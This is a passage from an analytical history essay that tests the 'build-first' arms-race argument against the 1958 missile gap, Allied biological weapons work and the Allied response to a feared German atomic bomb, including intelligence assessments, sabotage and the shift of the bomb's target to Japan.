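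Belfield (2022), in *Are you really in a race?*, tells the story mainly from Daniel Ellsberg's memoir, *The Doomsday Machine*. Ellsberg was then a young analyst at RAND, a research organisation that worked largely for the US Air Force. He and his colleagues worried above all that Soviet missiles might destroy most American bombers on the ground, leaving the United States unable to retaliate. The Soviet leaders could then attack or simply make demands. If they had been right about this danger, a few hundred missiles would have been a decisive weapon.

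The secret estimates were at their most alarming in the summer of 1958. According to Ellsberg, the Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviets to have several hundred ICBMs almost certainly by 1960 or 1961, and perhaps as early as 1959 with a crash effort. Both expected thousands later in the decade. Ellsberg worked seventy-hour weeks that summer. He and another young colleague did not join RAND's generous pension scheme because neither expected to live long enough to collect.

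In September 1961 the official estimate of the Soviet ICBM force fell to 10 to 25 launchers, far below the hundreds that analysts had feared. Ellsberg writes that the Soviet Union had exactly four ICBMs, all at Plesetsk, while the United States had about forty in operation.

The number also undermined Ellsberg's beliefs about Soviet aims. The Soviet Union could have built many more missiles in the years after its first test, and he thought 1959 to 1962 was its only chance to get enough of them to disarm the United States. It didn't take that chance, which was evidence against the belief that its leaders, like Hitler, were bent on world conquest. The missile gap argument therefore failed on premise 3, about what the rival would do with a monopoly or a large lead, as well as on premise 2.

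The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers think that a prankster who points a realistic fake gun at someone becomes liable to defensive force because he has culpably made himself look dangerous. By the same reasoning, Khrushchev could hardly complain that the Americans had believed him, but Soviet citizens could, since they had not made the boast and the new American missiles endangered them.

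Starting a build-up in 1957 was reasonable on the evidence, and Belfield agrees that American decisions around 1957 to 1959 are defensible. The government's handling of doubts is harder to defend. Officials sidelined the views of the Army and the Navy, which had disagreed with the high estimates. All the services had budgets to protect, so the Army and Navy figures needed scrutiny too, but the disagreement was a good reason to look harder. In 1961, officials classified the new estimate above top secret. Deputy defense secretary Roswell Gilpatric made the American lead public in a speech that October, but the build-up continued.

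Some of the build-up had other justifications. Missiles in hardened silos or submarines are harder to destroy than bombers on an airfield, so a state that wants only to deter has a reason to prefer them even if its rival has only four missiles. Belfield suggests that the scare brought American ICBMs forward by around five years. That seems too long, because the United States was already testing an ICBM in June 1957, before Sputnik and the Gaither Report. The scare probably had more effect on how many missiles the United States built, and how quickly.

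Ellsberg later said of himself and his colleagues, "Unintentionally, yet inexcusably, we made our country and the world less safe." By calling the error inexcusable, he rejected the defence that a reasonable mistake would normally provide. It counts in his favour that he relied on official estimates a junior analyst could not easily check. But he blamed his security clearances for misleading him, because secret reports seemed so authoritative to the few people allowed to read them. An analyst who never asks why two of the armed services disagree with those reports has a weaker excuse than one who asks and gets no answer.

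### Biological weapons and the wrong enemy

The Allies made a similar mistake during the Second World War. Britain began work on biological weapons at Porton Down, its chemical warfare centre, in 1940, and the United States set up a programme in 1942. Both acted partly out of fear of a German programme. The fear had some basis, because German agents had infected horses and mules with anthrax and glanders during the First World War. British scientists tested anthrax bombs on sheep on the Scottish island of Gruinard in 1942 and 1943. Britain also made five million cattle cakes containing anthrax so that it could retaliate against German livestock. Before the Normandy landings, the Allies prepared more than a million doses of a vaccine against botulinum toxin.

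After the war, Allied investigators found that German research on biological weapons had remained small and mostly defensive. Hitler had forbidden offensive work in 1942, although some officials and scientists had wanted to do more. The Allies never used their own biological weapons against Germany, but Gruinard remained closed to the public until 1990.

Japan, however, did have a large offensive programme. Its Unit 731 killed thousands of prisoners in occupied Manchuria, many of them in experiments, and Japanese forces spread plague in Chinese cities. A government that asked in 1940 whether any enemy was developing biological weapons should have answered yes. But the cattle cakes were meant for Germany and did nothing to protect anyone in China. So *p* should be the chance that a particular rival will get the weapon, and the state also needs a reason to think its own weapon would restrain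 that rival.

The vaccine was much easier to justify than the anthrax. A government that reasonably fears a biological attack can vaccinate its soldiers at little risk to anyone else, so even a low *p* is enough. The anthrax cattle cakes needed better evidence because they added a new danger.

### False alarms and base rates

Belfield concludes from the missile gap, and from the fear of a German atomic bomb, that people should be highly confident that a rival is sprinting before they support a sprint of their own. He also urges caution when someone tells them that they are in a race but that the evidence is secret. His other examples include the "bomber gap" of the mid-1950s, when the United States estimated that the Soviet Union had hundreds of long-range bombers. The Soviet Union had only 30 of the relevant type in 1956, and the United States built up a fleet of more than 2,500. In the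 1970s the Soviet Union made a similar mistake when it expanded its secret biological weapons programme, partly because it assumed that the United States would cheat on the new ban. President Nixon had actually ended the American programme.

One reader of Belfield's essay objected that both of its main cases support the same view, while cases that point the other way are mentioned only briefly and do not affect the conclusions. In one of those cases, American officials expected the Soviet Union to need about ten years to build an atomic bomb, and it took four. Belfield replied that he meant the essay as a cautionary tale to make people stop and check, and that he had not tried to show that false alarms are more common than missed threats.

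The reply is fair, but it limits what the cases can support. To estimate *p* from history, someone would have to count all the occasions on which a government feared a rival's programme, including those on which it was right. A list of well-known false alarms can't provide this base rate. Belfield suggests some reasons to expect overestimates, such as paranoia and the interest of arms makers and armed forces in larger budgets. These are plausible, but secrecy can lead to underestimates, because a rival that is building a weapon will usually try to hide it.

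Even if eight alarms in ten were false, *p* would be 20% after an alarm, which is still above the model's threshold of 11%. To justify a demand for 90% confidence with *L* = 100 and *l* = 20, *h* would have to be 720, which would make the state's own weapon nine times as dangerous as the harm it was meant to prevent. Belfield might accept a high *h* because he is writing mainly about advanced AI, which he thinks would be very dangerous for anyone to build in a hurry. For a weapon that its owner can control reasonably well, requiring 90% confidence is too strict.

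His advice to find out first does not depend on a base rate. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022) similarly calls for gathering intelligence vigorously and assessing it soberly, and warns against both complacency and alarm. Such work would have been worthwhile in 1958 even if the missile gap had been real, because American planners would have learned how many missiles they faced and where they were.

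## The German bomb programme and what the Allies knew

The fear of a German atomic bomb proved as mistaken as the fear of a missile gap, but it started from better evidence. Chemists in Berlin had discovered fission. Werner Heisenberg, who had won a Nobel Prize for helping create quantum mechanics, had stayed in Germany, as had many other good physicists. Germany controlled the Czechoslovakian uranium mines, and in 1940 its army took about 1,200 tons of uranium ore from Belgium. That year it also occupied Norway, which had the world's only large source of heavy water, a rare form of water that helps sustain a chain reaction by slowing neutrons.

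Germans had thought of the build-first argument too. Plokhy, in *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*, quotes a letter that the Hamburg scientist Paul Harteck sent to the military authorities in April 1939, more than three months before Einstein signed his. Harteck predicted an explosive many times more powerful than any existing one, and added, "That country which first makes use of it has an unsurpassable advantage over others."

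### The British case for starting

Frisch and Peierls (1940), refugee physicists working in Birmingham, gave the general worry a technical basis in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*. They calculated that about a pound of uranium-235, the form that makes up 0.7% of natural uranium, would explode with the force of 1,000 tons of dynamite. They had no information that anyone in Germany had thought of the same weapon, but because the theoretical data were all in print, they thought it "quite conceivable" that Germany was developing it.

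They wrote that no shelter would protect large numbers of people and that the best reply to a German bomb would be to threaten Germany with a similar one. Separating the uranium would take several months at best, so it would be too late to start once Germany was known to have the bomb. They therefore urged Britain to start production as soon as possible, even if it did not intend to attack with the weapon. They thought Britain might not want to use it because the radioactivity would probably kill many civilians.

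The Frisch–Peierls memorandum contains nearly the whole build-first argument, with deterrence as the way to deny the rival its advantage. Its weakest part is the premise about Germany, which is only that a German bomb was conceivable. Frisch and Peierls suggested ways to test this, such as watching the uranium mines and finding out what Klaus Clusius, the German inventor of the best separation method, was doing. But they also believed that a separation plant could be too small to attract attention, in which case a search that found nothing would prove little. They had badly underestimated the amount of uranium needed (the Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kg), which made a German bomb look both easier to build and easier to hide.

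The British government set up a committee, code-named MAUD, to examine the idea. In July 1941 its members reported that they had begun with more scepticism than belief but now thought a bomb practicable (MAUD Committee, 1941). They estimated that a bomb would need about 25 lb of uranium-235, that a plant costing some £5 million could make three bombs a month, and that the material for the first could be ready by the end of 1943.

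The committee had little evidence about Germany. It knew that the Germans had gone to great trouble to secure heavy water, which it thought unlikely to be of immediate value in the war. It feared that the Germans might have realised this too, and that any capable physicist could think of the British approach. This is a weak inference, because an interest in heavy water was at least as consistent with harmless research as with work on a bomb.

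The committee also had reasons besides the German threat. It expected the bomb to produce decisive results in the war, and it argued that the work would be worthwhile even if the war ended first, because no nation would want to be caught without such a weapon.

According to *The Manhattan Project: Making the Atomic Bomb*, a history on the Atomic Archive website, the report also encouraged the Americans who wanted a larger programme, and reminded them that much of a leading Berlin institute had been working on uranium since spring 1940. In November 1941 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences (1941) warned that atomic explosives might dominate military action within a few years.

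### What Germany did

The German Army Ordnance Office took over uranium research when the war began, and gathered the country's leading nuclear physicists in a group called the Uranium Club. They worked mainly on reactors. A reactor can be a step towards a bomb because it turns some of its uranium into plutonium, which can also fuel a bomb. Chemists can extract the plutonium without separating two forms of the same element. Heisenberg's colleague Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker saw in 1940 that a reactor might produce a new explosive.

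In December 1941, with the campaign in Russia going badly, the order came to stop research that would not produce results in time for the war. The army decided to hand the project back to the Reich Research Council, a civilian body. In June 1942 the munitions minister, Albert Speer, became convinced that trying to develop a bomb was futile, and backed the V-2 rocket instead. Uranium research continued at nine institutes, but none achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction.

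German and American reactor research was roughly level until the middle of 1942, when physicists in Leipzig and Chicago both built reactors that multiplied neutrons, although the American experiment was much larger. Most of the figures for later events come from *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026).

| | German uranium project | Manhattan Project |
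|---|---|---|
| Cost | About 10 million marks, or $4 million | About $2 billion |
| People | Several dozen scientists | About 125,000 at the peak in mid-1944 |
| Uranium metal | About 13,700 kg in the whole war | About 100,000 kg in a single reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee |
| Reactors | Last experiment in spring 1945, not self-sustaining | First self-sustaining reactor in December 1942; three large plutonium reactors by February 1945 |

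The electricity for one of the uranium plants at Oak Ridge cost nearly $8 million, about twice the budget of the entire German project.

### Whether Germany could have built one

To judge Germany's chances, Popp and his co-authors took costs, workforces and timetables from the Manhattan Project and the V-2 programme. The first cost about two billion dollars and the second about two billion Reichsmarks, which they think was a similar burden on the two economies. The V-2 therefore gives an idea of how much Germany could spend on a single weapon. They set the deadline for a German bomb at June 1944, when the Allies landed in Normandy, or the end of 1944 at the latest, because a few bombs could not have changed the war after that.

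They conclude that a uranium bomb was out of Germany's reach. Oak Ridge cost about $1.2 billion and by the end of 1945 had produced enough uranium for only three or four bombs. The Germans gave up one separation method in the autumn of 1941 because it worked poorly with uranium, and their centrifuges never got beyond experiments. Electricity was perhaps a smaller obstacle, since at the end of the war Oak Ridge was using the equivalent of about 3% of Germany's 1943 output. But Allied bombers could hardly have missed a plant of that size.

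Plutonium would have been cheaper. The American plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington State, cost about $390 million, roughly half the price of the V-2 programme at the 1940 exchange rate. But a reactor makes only about three-quarters of a gram of plutonium a day per megawatt of power, and a bomb needs about 6 kg. The first American heavy-water reactor, which started up in 1944 with 6,300 kg of heavy water, ran at 300 kilowatts. At that power, it would have taken about seventy years to make enough plutonium for one bomb.

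A 100-megawatt reactor would have made enough plutonium for a bomb in about 80 days. Germany would probably have had to put such a reactor underground, together with a plant for handling the intensely radioactive fuel. Germany also had no suitable cyclotron of its own until the war was nearly over, and American chemists had used one to make their first traces of plutonium. Popp and his co-authors conclude that Germany might have had a few plutonium bombs in 1944 if it had started a large, well-organised programme by about mid-1940, but that the chance of success would have been low even so.

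This conclusion depends heavily on the deadline, which is based on how the war actually went. Nobody knew in 1940 when Germany would start to lose. If the war had lasted until 1947, a programme begun in 1942 might have been early enough. The study is good evidence that Germany would not have a bomb by 1944, but it doesn't show that the Allies ought to have known this when they started their own programme.

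### Whether the Germans tried

The historian Mark Walker, who has written several books on the German project, puts more weight on the German state's decisions. In his introduction to *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* (2024), he explains that Germany did not need powerful new weapons while it was winning quickly, so the research had low priority and made modest progress. The work continued later because the Americans, who had far greater resources, seemed to be doing it too.

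Walker thinks that whether the scientists tried to build a bomb depends on what "try" means. Germany did not make the enormous industrial effort that a bomb required, but the scientists worked as hard as they could with the materials they had.

Popp and colleagues reject the second half of this answer. They say the German bomb programme did not fail, because it never started. The army's February 1942 review of the project drew on 140 secret reports, and its technical part describes no work on plutonium or on the physics of an explosion. Nobody in Germany produced an equivalent of the memorandum that Frisch and Peierls had apparently written in a few days. German journals published some 500 wartime papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays, many by the people who would have been needed for a bomb.

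Popp and his co-authors have the better case on how hard the German scientists worked towards a bomb, though not a complete one. The army's review estimated that a bomb would need between 10 and 100 kg of explosive, which is about right, so someone had given the question some thought. A shortage of equipment also limited what the scientists could try. Popp and his co-authors themselves point out that Otto Hahn, the co-discoverer of fission, could not have made enough plutonium to study without a cyclotron. Part of the disagreement is about words. In *Mark Walker, Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, a review of Walker's book, Reed (2025) wrote of a German programme that had "failed so spectacularly". A year later he co-signed the claim that Germany had no bomb programme that could have failed.

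After the war, a story spread that Heisenberg and his colleagues had deliberately held back. Walker calls this the legend of Copenhagen, after the city where Heisenberg visited the physicist Niels Bohr in 1941. The best evidence against it comes from Farm Hall, an English country house where British intelligence detained ten German scientists in 1945 and secretly recorded them. *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) describes their disbelief at the news of Hiroshima. Heisenberg at first suggested that some American amateur had bluffed his own government. Wellerstein warns that only an English translation survives and that the men may have suspected the microphones. Still, scientists who had deliberately withheld a workable bomb would probably have been less surprised that one worked.

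Walker and his critics agree that Germany could get a bomb only if its government decided to spend billions of marks on one, and that it never did. For the build-first argument, this matters more than the scientists' motives. The Allies had to guess whether the German government had made that decision.

### What the Allies believed, and when

The British were the first to doubt that Germany had a crash programme to build a bomb. Peierls studied German scientific journals during the first years of the war and found no sign that large numbers of scientists were working on one. In August 1942 he and Klaus Fuchs, another refugee physicist, reported that the few relevant papers of the past six months mostly dealt with minor matters. These findings were reassuring but not conclusive. Fuchs had warned in an earlier report that a German paper might be a "blind", published to mislead the Allies.

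American fears, by contrast, peaked in mid-1942. That June Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they should be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the first American bombs were due. He had no intelligence about German work and was reasoning from American progress, on the cautious assumption that German physicists were just as capable. The warning also supported his request for a faster programme. Speer made his decision that same month. If Popp and his co-authors are right, Germany's last real chance to start had passed about two years earlier.

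Compton's memo also called for more intelligence work, but the United States was slow to provide it. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Alsos Mission* (2014) attributes part of the difficulty to secrecy. The Manhattan Project's leaders could not tell military intelligence about atomic energy, and officers who knew nothing about it could not judge German progress. General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, did not propose a special unit under the project's own control until the autumn of 1943, more than a year after the United States had committed to production. Since the government justified so large a programme by German progress, it should have started investigating that progress much sooner.

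By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German project was making no real progress. It had a spy in Germany, Paul Rosbaud, who worked for a scientific publisher. It could follow Heisenberg's movements easily, and it saw none of the factories that a bomb would need. In January 1944 General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, agreed that a German atomic attack was unlikely. But he would not treat this as final until someone had explained German scientists' early interest in the problem and the reports that Germany had plenty of uranium.

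Groves was right that the British had failed to find a bomb project but had not shown that none existed. He also had reason to fear that the Germans might make plutonium quickly by using forced labour and ignoring safety, given how they built the V-2. But finding nothing was much stronger evidence in 1944 than it would have been in 1940. Frisch and Peierls had imagined an inconspicuous plant, whereas Groves was running factories that employed tens of thousands of people. A German effort on anything like that scale would have been hard to hide, so the failure to find one was strong evidence that none existed. A stock of ore that nobody could account for did little to weaken that evidence.

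Other Americans were already less worried. In March 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, wrote to a security officer about a German paper that, taken at face value, suggested ignorance of a point decisive for the American programme, though he added that the ignorance might be feigned. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told members of Congress in February that the United States was probably in a race with the enemy, but by June he was describing the race in the past tense.

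The special unit, known as the Alsos mission, followed the Allied armies across Europe. In Paris in August 1944, the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie told its investigators that he thought the Germans had made little progress, but many of the investigators did not entirely trust him. Stronger evidence came in November from Strasbourg, where Weizsäcker had been a professor and had left papers. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, studied what it found there and concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and was "not likely to have one in a reasonable time".

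Even Goudsmit wanted to confirm this, and Groves remained cautious. A further clue came in February 1945, when German intelligence sent questions about American uranium research to a radio station that it believed its agent was running freely, but that the FBI controlled. According to Wellerstein, the questions dealt with heavy water, radiation protection and the coating of uranium rods, and did not mention enrichment. This suggested that the Germans were still trying to build a reactor.

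In April 1945 American and British officers found about 1,100 tons of uranium ore near Stassfurt, in central Germany, and Groves told Marshall that the find seemed to rule out a German atomic bomb in the war. That month the Alsos mission reached Heisenberg's last reactor at Haigerloch, in the south-west. Stories of a German nuclear test in March 1945 still circulate, but Popp and his co-authors dismiss the best-known version because the fusion bombs it describes could not have worked.

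*The Race for the Bomb*, from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, quotes Wellerstein describing this growth in knowledge as gradual. When the Allies "knew" therefore depends on how much certainty one demands. Groves still had doubts almost until Germany surrendered, but the British assessment of late 1943 was already good enough to warrant a serious review of whether the German threat still justified the programme.

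### Sabotage, bombing and the plan to kill Heisenberg

While building their own bomb, the Allies also tried to sabotage the German programme. In November 1942 Britain sent soldiers in two gliders to destroy the heavy-water plant at Vemork, in Norway. Both gliders crashed, the Germans executed the survivors, and 41 men died in all. In February 1943 a small group of Norwegian commandos led by Joachim Rønneberg got into the plant, blew up the heavy-water equipment and escaped without a casualty on either side.

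The Germans repaired the plant within months. American bombers attacked it in November 1943 and killed about twenty Norwegian civilians. The Germans then tried to move the remaining heavy water to Germany, and in February 1944 saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it, killing 18 people, most of them Norwegian. The National Museum's account, following the *New York Times*, credits Rønneberg's raid with slowing the German project but not stopping it.

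The raids probably prevented less than their reputation suggests. Harteck's improved process eventually produced up to 180 kg of heavy water a month. At that rate the Germans would have needed almost three years to fill a reactor like the American one of 1944, and then a far more powerful reactor to make plutonium in useful amounts. But the planners in London could not have known how far the Germans were from a bomb, and the commando raid was a precaution that did little harm. The bombing and the sinking of the ferry are harder to justify, because they killed Norwegians living under German occupation to stop a project that posed little danger by then.

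Bombing also disrupted research inside Germany, including the work on centrifuges. The largest raid on a uranium plant, however, took place because Groves did not want the Soviet Union to capture the plant. On 15 March 1945 more than 600 American bombers destroyed the Auer works at Oranienburg, north of Berlin.

The plan against Heisenberg was even less likely to help. In December 1944 American intelligence sent Moe Berg, a former baseball player, to hear him lecture in Zurich. Berg carried a pistol and reportedly had orders to shoot Heisenberg if the lecture suggested that a German bomb was near. Berg heard nothing to suggest this and did not shoot. Goudsmit had concluded a few weeks earlier that Germany was not close to a bomb. Killing Heisenberg would have achieved nothing if that was true, and if it was false, many other people would have known how to finish the bomb.

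In 1942 these measures could not have replaced an Allied bomb as insurance. Saboteurs could attack only what the Allies had found, and the Allies were most afraid of a programme they had not found. Destroying heavy water would not have stopped a plant that enriched uranium or a reactor that used graphite.

But the Allied bomb could offer protection only if Germany got its own in about 1945 or later. If Compton had been right about 1943, the Allies would have faced German atomic bombs for about two years without having any themselves, and only raids could have helped in time. By 1944 the Allies knew how large the necessary factories would be, had agents and aircraft looking for them, and could bomb most of what they found. The main exception was factories in tunnels, which bombers had little chance of destroying. Still, watching and bombing together offered much of the protection that the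 Allied bomb was supposed to provide, so the claim that only the bomb could provide it was much weaker in 1944 than in 1942.

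## What the atomic bomb case shows and does not show

American planners discussed dropping the first bomb on a Japanese target months before British intelligence concluded that the German project was making little progress. The earliest known discussion of a target took place on 5 May 1943 in the Military Policy Committee, the small group of scientists and officers that oversaw the Manhattan Project. According to Groves's minutes, most members present favoured a Japanese fleet in the harbour of Truk, a naval base in the Pacific. One general suggested Tokyo, but others wanted the bomb to fall in deep water, where it would be hard to salvage if it failed to explode. They preferred a Japanese target because the Japanese were less likely than the Germans to learn anything from a dud.

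German skill in physics had been the reason for building the bomb, and the committee now treated it as a reason to use the bomb on a country with less of that skill. The committee was still worried about Germany, and at the same meeting it discussed the raid on the Norwegian heavy-water plant.

### How Japan became the target

The minutes record a discussion but no decision, and the first bomb was still two years away. Arjun Makhijani, an American nuclear researcher who examined the evidence in 1995, calls it fragmentary. Later in 1943 the project chose the B-29, which the United States never meant to use in Europe, to carry the bomb. The official historians took this as a sign that Japan was already the target. But Groves kept the British Lancaster in reserve, and the head of the army's air forces insisted on an American plane, so the choice of aircraft is weak evidence of the intended target.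 Better evidence comes from September 1944, when Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that the bomb "might perhaps, after mature consideration, be used against the Japanese". Their summary does not mention using it on Germany, although the Alsos mission did not reach the papers in Strasbourg until two months later.

Groves (1945) wrote in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, on 23 April 1945, two weeks before Germany surrendered, that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan". "Always" is too strong, because Groves recalled in his memoirs that Roosevelt had told him, shortly before the Yalta conference of February 1945, to be ready to bomb Germany if the war in Europe was still going on. Planners seem to have assumed from 1943 that Japan would probably be the first target, without ever deciding to spare Germany.

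The same memorandum shows how far the official reason for the bomb had moved from the fear of a German one. Groves wrote that the bomb was meant to win the war sooner with fewer American losses and to keep the United States ahead in atomic weapons afterwards. He then recounted the project's history from the discovery of fission without mentioning that fear. Germany first appears near the end, in a section on foreign activities.

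However, winning the war sooner had been an aim from early on. In March 1942 Vannevar Bush, Roosevelt's chief science adviser, told the president that atomic bombs might determine the outcome of the war, and only then added that it would be very serious if the enemy had them first. The British MAUD Committee had also hoped for decisive results. Both governments therefore had two reasons to build the bomb, to win sooner and to avoid the enemy having it first, and they later lost the second. Bush knew that the difference between these reasons mattered, since in June 1943 he told Roosevelt that the emphasis of the programme would shift if they had Japan in mind instead of Germany.

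For many of the scientists, Germany was the only reason to build the bomb. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, told Makhijani that the 1943 minutes amazed him, because he and his colleagues had believed until the German surrender that Germany was the first target. Glenn Seaborg, whose team first isolated plutonium, had much the same memory. Both men were recalling events from fifty years earlier, but their accounts agree, and there is no sign in the minutes that the committee meant to tell the laboratories what it had discussed.

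### Groves's remark and Rotblat's departure

In March 1944 Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, was lodging with James Chadwick, the head of the British mission, when Groves came to dinner. According to Rotblat, Groves remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. This shocked Rotblat, because thousands of Soviet soldiers were dying every day fighting Germany.

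Rotblat is the only source for Groves's remark that the real purpose of the project was to subdue the Russians, and he published it 41 years later. Rotblat (1985), in *Leaving the bomb project*, admitted that he might not have Groves's exact words, and the wording has varied since. When he spoke to the historian Martin Sherwin in 1989, in the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*, subduing the Russians had become one purpose of the project. *Joseph Rotblat* (Underwood, 2009) gives it as the primary reason, along with defeating Stalin. If subduing the Russians was the real purpose, the German threat was only a pretext, but if it was one purpose among several, Groves could still have been worried about Germany.

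Robert Norris, Groves's biographer, checked the story against Groves's appointment book in a comment on an article by Wellerstein (2012), *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*. Groves visited Los Alamos twice that March, so the dinner could have happened. But Rotblat told Sherwin that he had arrived at Los Alamos in January, when in fact he visited Groves's office in Washington on 25 February, apparently on his way there, so he misremembered the date by a few weeks. Wellerstein finds the remark plausible, if a little "too perfect".

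Groves later said something similar at the 1954 hearing on Oppenheimer's security clearance. He testified that within about two weeks of taking charge he regarded Russia as the enemy, and that he ran the project on that basis. He may have exaggerated, because by 1954 an early distrust of Russia reflected well on him. In his memorandum of April 1945 he did complain of Soviet spying since early 1943, but he did not describe the bomb as a weapon against the Soviet Union. He probably did say something like this to Rotblat. But the remark is evidence only of what Groves thought, and he managed the project without the authority to decide its purpose.

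The remark did not make Rotblat leave. He had started work on the bomb in 1939 because he thought that only a threat to retaliate could stop Hitler from using one. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he said that the size of the American effort persuaded him, soon after he arrived, that Germany could not match it. He stayed in case the Germans had found a shortcut. Late in 1944 Chadwick told him that, according to intelligence reports, they were not working on a bomb. Rotblat asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

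Even this part of the story is uncertain in places. Rotblat was sure that he heard the news in October, but The New York Review of Books traces it to what the Alsos mission found in Strasbourg, which would mean late November at the earliest. October is possible, since the British had reached the same conclusion a year before. His biographer Andrew Brown has argued that Rotblat left partly under pressure. Rotblat had refused to give up his Polish nationality, and Groves was in a dispute with the British over French scientists who wanted to go home to Paris, so it suited Chadwick to send the non-British members of his team away. In *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, Brown (2025) still calls the circumstances "far more complicated" than Rotblat's account, though "no less noble". Rotblat had warned readers in 1985 that he was leaving out personal matters of some importance. His wife was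 in Poland, and he had not heard from her for years.

These doubts affect how much credit Rotblat deserves for leaving, but they barely weaken his argument. His only reason for working on the bomb no longer applied. The same was true of anyone else who had joined only because of Germany, whether or not Chadwick wanted them to leave.

### Why his colleagues stayed

Rotblat seems to have been the only scientist who left Los Alamos on these grounds. Security officers had a file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He could show that its details were false, but the officers still forbade him to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. His knowledge of their reasons for staying came from earlier conversations and from much later ones.

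The reason Rotblat heard most often for staying on the project was curiosity. People wanted to see whether their calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Others expected the bomb to save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and reports of Japanese cruelty to prisoners had hardened many of them. Some agreed that the project should stop but feared for their careers. According to Rotblat, all these groups together were a minority, and most scientists were content to let other people decide what to do with their work.

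He may have been too hard on them. If Bethe and Seaborg remembered correctly, many people at Los Alamos still thought in early 1945 that they were building a bomb for use against Germany, and few had seen the intelligence that Chadwick passed on. They could see that Germany was losing, but so could Rotblat for most of 1944, and he stayed. After 7 May 1945 they no longer had this excuse. Robert Wilson, who led the group in which Rotblat had worked, said in the documentary *The Day After Trinity* that he could not understand why he had not walked away when Germany was defeated, and that the idea simply was not in the air.

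Scientists discussed it more in Chicago, where they had finished most of their work on plutonium and had time to think. In June 1945 a committee of seven under James Franck, a Nobel laureate who had left Germany in 1933, sent the government what became known as the Franck Report. The committee advised against a surprise attack on Japan and proposed a demonstration in a desert or on a barren island, in front of observers from many countries. It warned that a surprise attack would make an arms race more likely and international control harder. It also anticipated the argument that Congress and the public would want a return on their money, and answered that Americans could accept keeping a terrible weapon in reserve, as they had with poison gas.

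The Franck Report, dated 11 June, came too late to have much effect. Stimson had set up the Interim Committee in May to advise on atomic policy. According to a history published by OSTI, the US Department of Energy's scientific information office, he told Truman on 6 June that the committee recommended using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. After the Franck Report, four senior scientists, including Oppenheimer, considered a demonstration of the bomb and replied on 16 June that they could propose none likely to end the war.

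Leo Szilard, who had drafted Einstein's letter in 1939, made a last attempt in July with a petition to Truman that seventy scientists in Chicago signed. They wrote that until recently they had feared an atomic attack on the United States, against which a counterattack might be the only defence, and that Germany's defeat had averted this danger. They came close to saying that the permission had expired. They said that atomic attacks on Japan could not be justified, at least unless the United States first published its terms in detail and Japan refused to surrender, so they did not rule out every use of the bomb. Neither they nor Franck's committee asked the government to stop making bombs. By then such a request would have been of little use, since the first test took place the day before the petition's date. Groves's office held the petition until 1 August, and Truman almost certainly never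 saw it.

### What carried the project on

Some of the pressure to finish the bomb came from the money already spent. By late 1944 the United States had built most of the factories, so the remaining cost was lower, though past spending is not in itself a reason to continue. A government that would not have started a two-billion-dollar project in 1944 to shorten the war with Japan might sensibly have finished one for that purpose once most of the money had been spent.

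Officials also had a less respectable motive, which was fear of an investigation. James Byrnes, who ran the Office of War Mobilization, warned Roosevelt in March 1945 that if the project failed, it would face "relentless investigation and criticism". An official in the War Department joked that if the project succeeded, Congress wouldn't investigate it, and if it failed, Congress would investigate nothing else. Officials might have found an unused bomb nearly as hard to explain as a failed one. Fear of an inquiry gave them a reason to want results, but it could not justify the bombing to its victims.

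Secrecy excluded most of the people who might have objected. The scientists didn't know about the targets, few members of Congress knew what they were paying for, and in 1944 the War Department turned away Senator Harry Truman when he wanted to look into the spending. Much of this secrecy was necessary in a war, and it would have been reckless to tell thousands of people that Germany had no bomb while German spies might be listening. But it meant that the officials who knew the bomb was no longer needed to beat Germany to it were mostly those who had another reason to build it.

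The new aims also made the change easy to miss. Nobody had to announce that the German threat was over and ask for a new mandate, because winning the war had always been one of the aims. In *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb*, Stimson (1947) described his last talk with Roosevelt about the bomb, in March 1945. They were concerned with whether it would work, what it would mean after the war, and what to tell the public when they first used it. They do not seem to have discussed whether to use it. In a passage of his memoirs reprinted by the blog Isegoria, Groves dates the first serious suggestion that the United States might not use the bomb to the weeks after Germany's surrender, when Robert Patterson, the under secretary of war, asked him whether the surrender altered the plans for Japan.

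By then preparations for using the bomb were well under way. The air force had trained and equipped a special unit to drop it. A committee had begun choosing Japanese targets on 27 April, while Germany was still fighting, and Derry and Ramsey (1945) reported to Groves in *Target Committee Recommendations* that it had cut sixteen possible areas to four. Britain had started its own research because of Germany, and under the Quebec Agreement of 1943 it could refuse consent to any use of the bomb. Its representative consented at a meeting of the Combined Policy Committee (1945) on 4 July, which the minutes record in one sentence. The order of 25 July allowed the air force to drop the first bomb after about 3 August and further bombs as soon as they were ready, so the second bomb required no further order, and someone would have had to intervene to prevent its use.

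### Ending the war with Japan as a new reason

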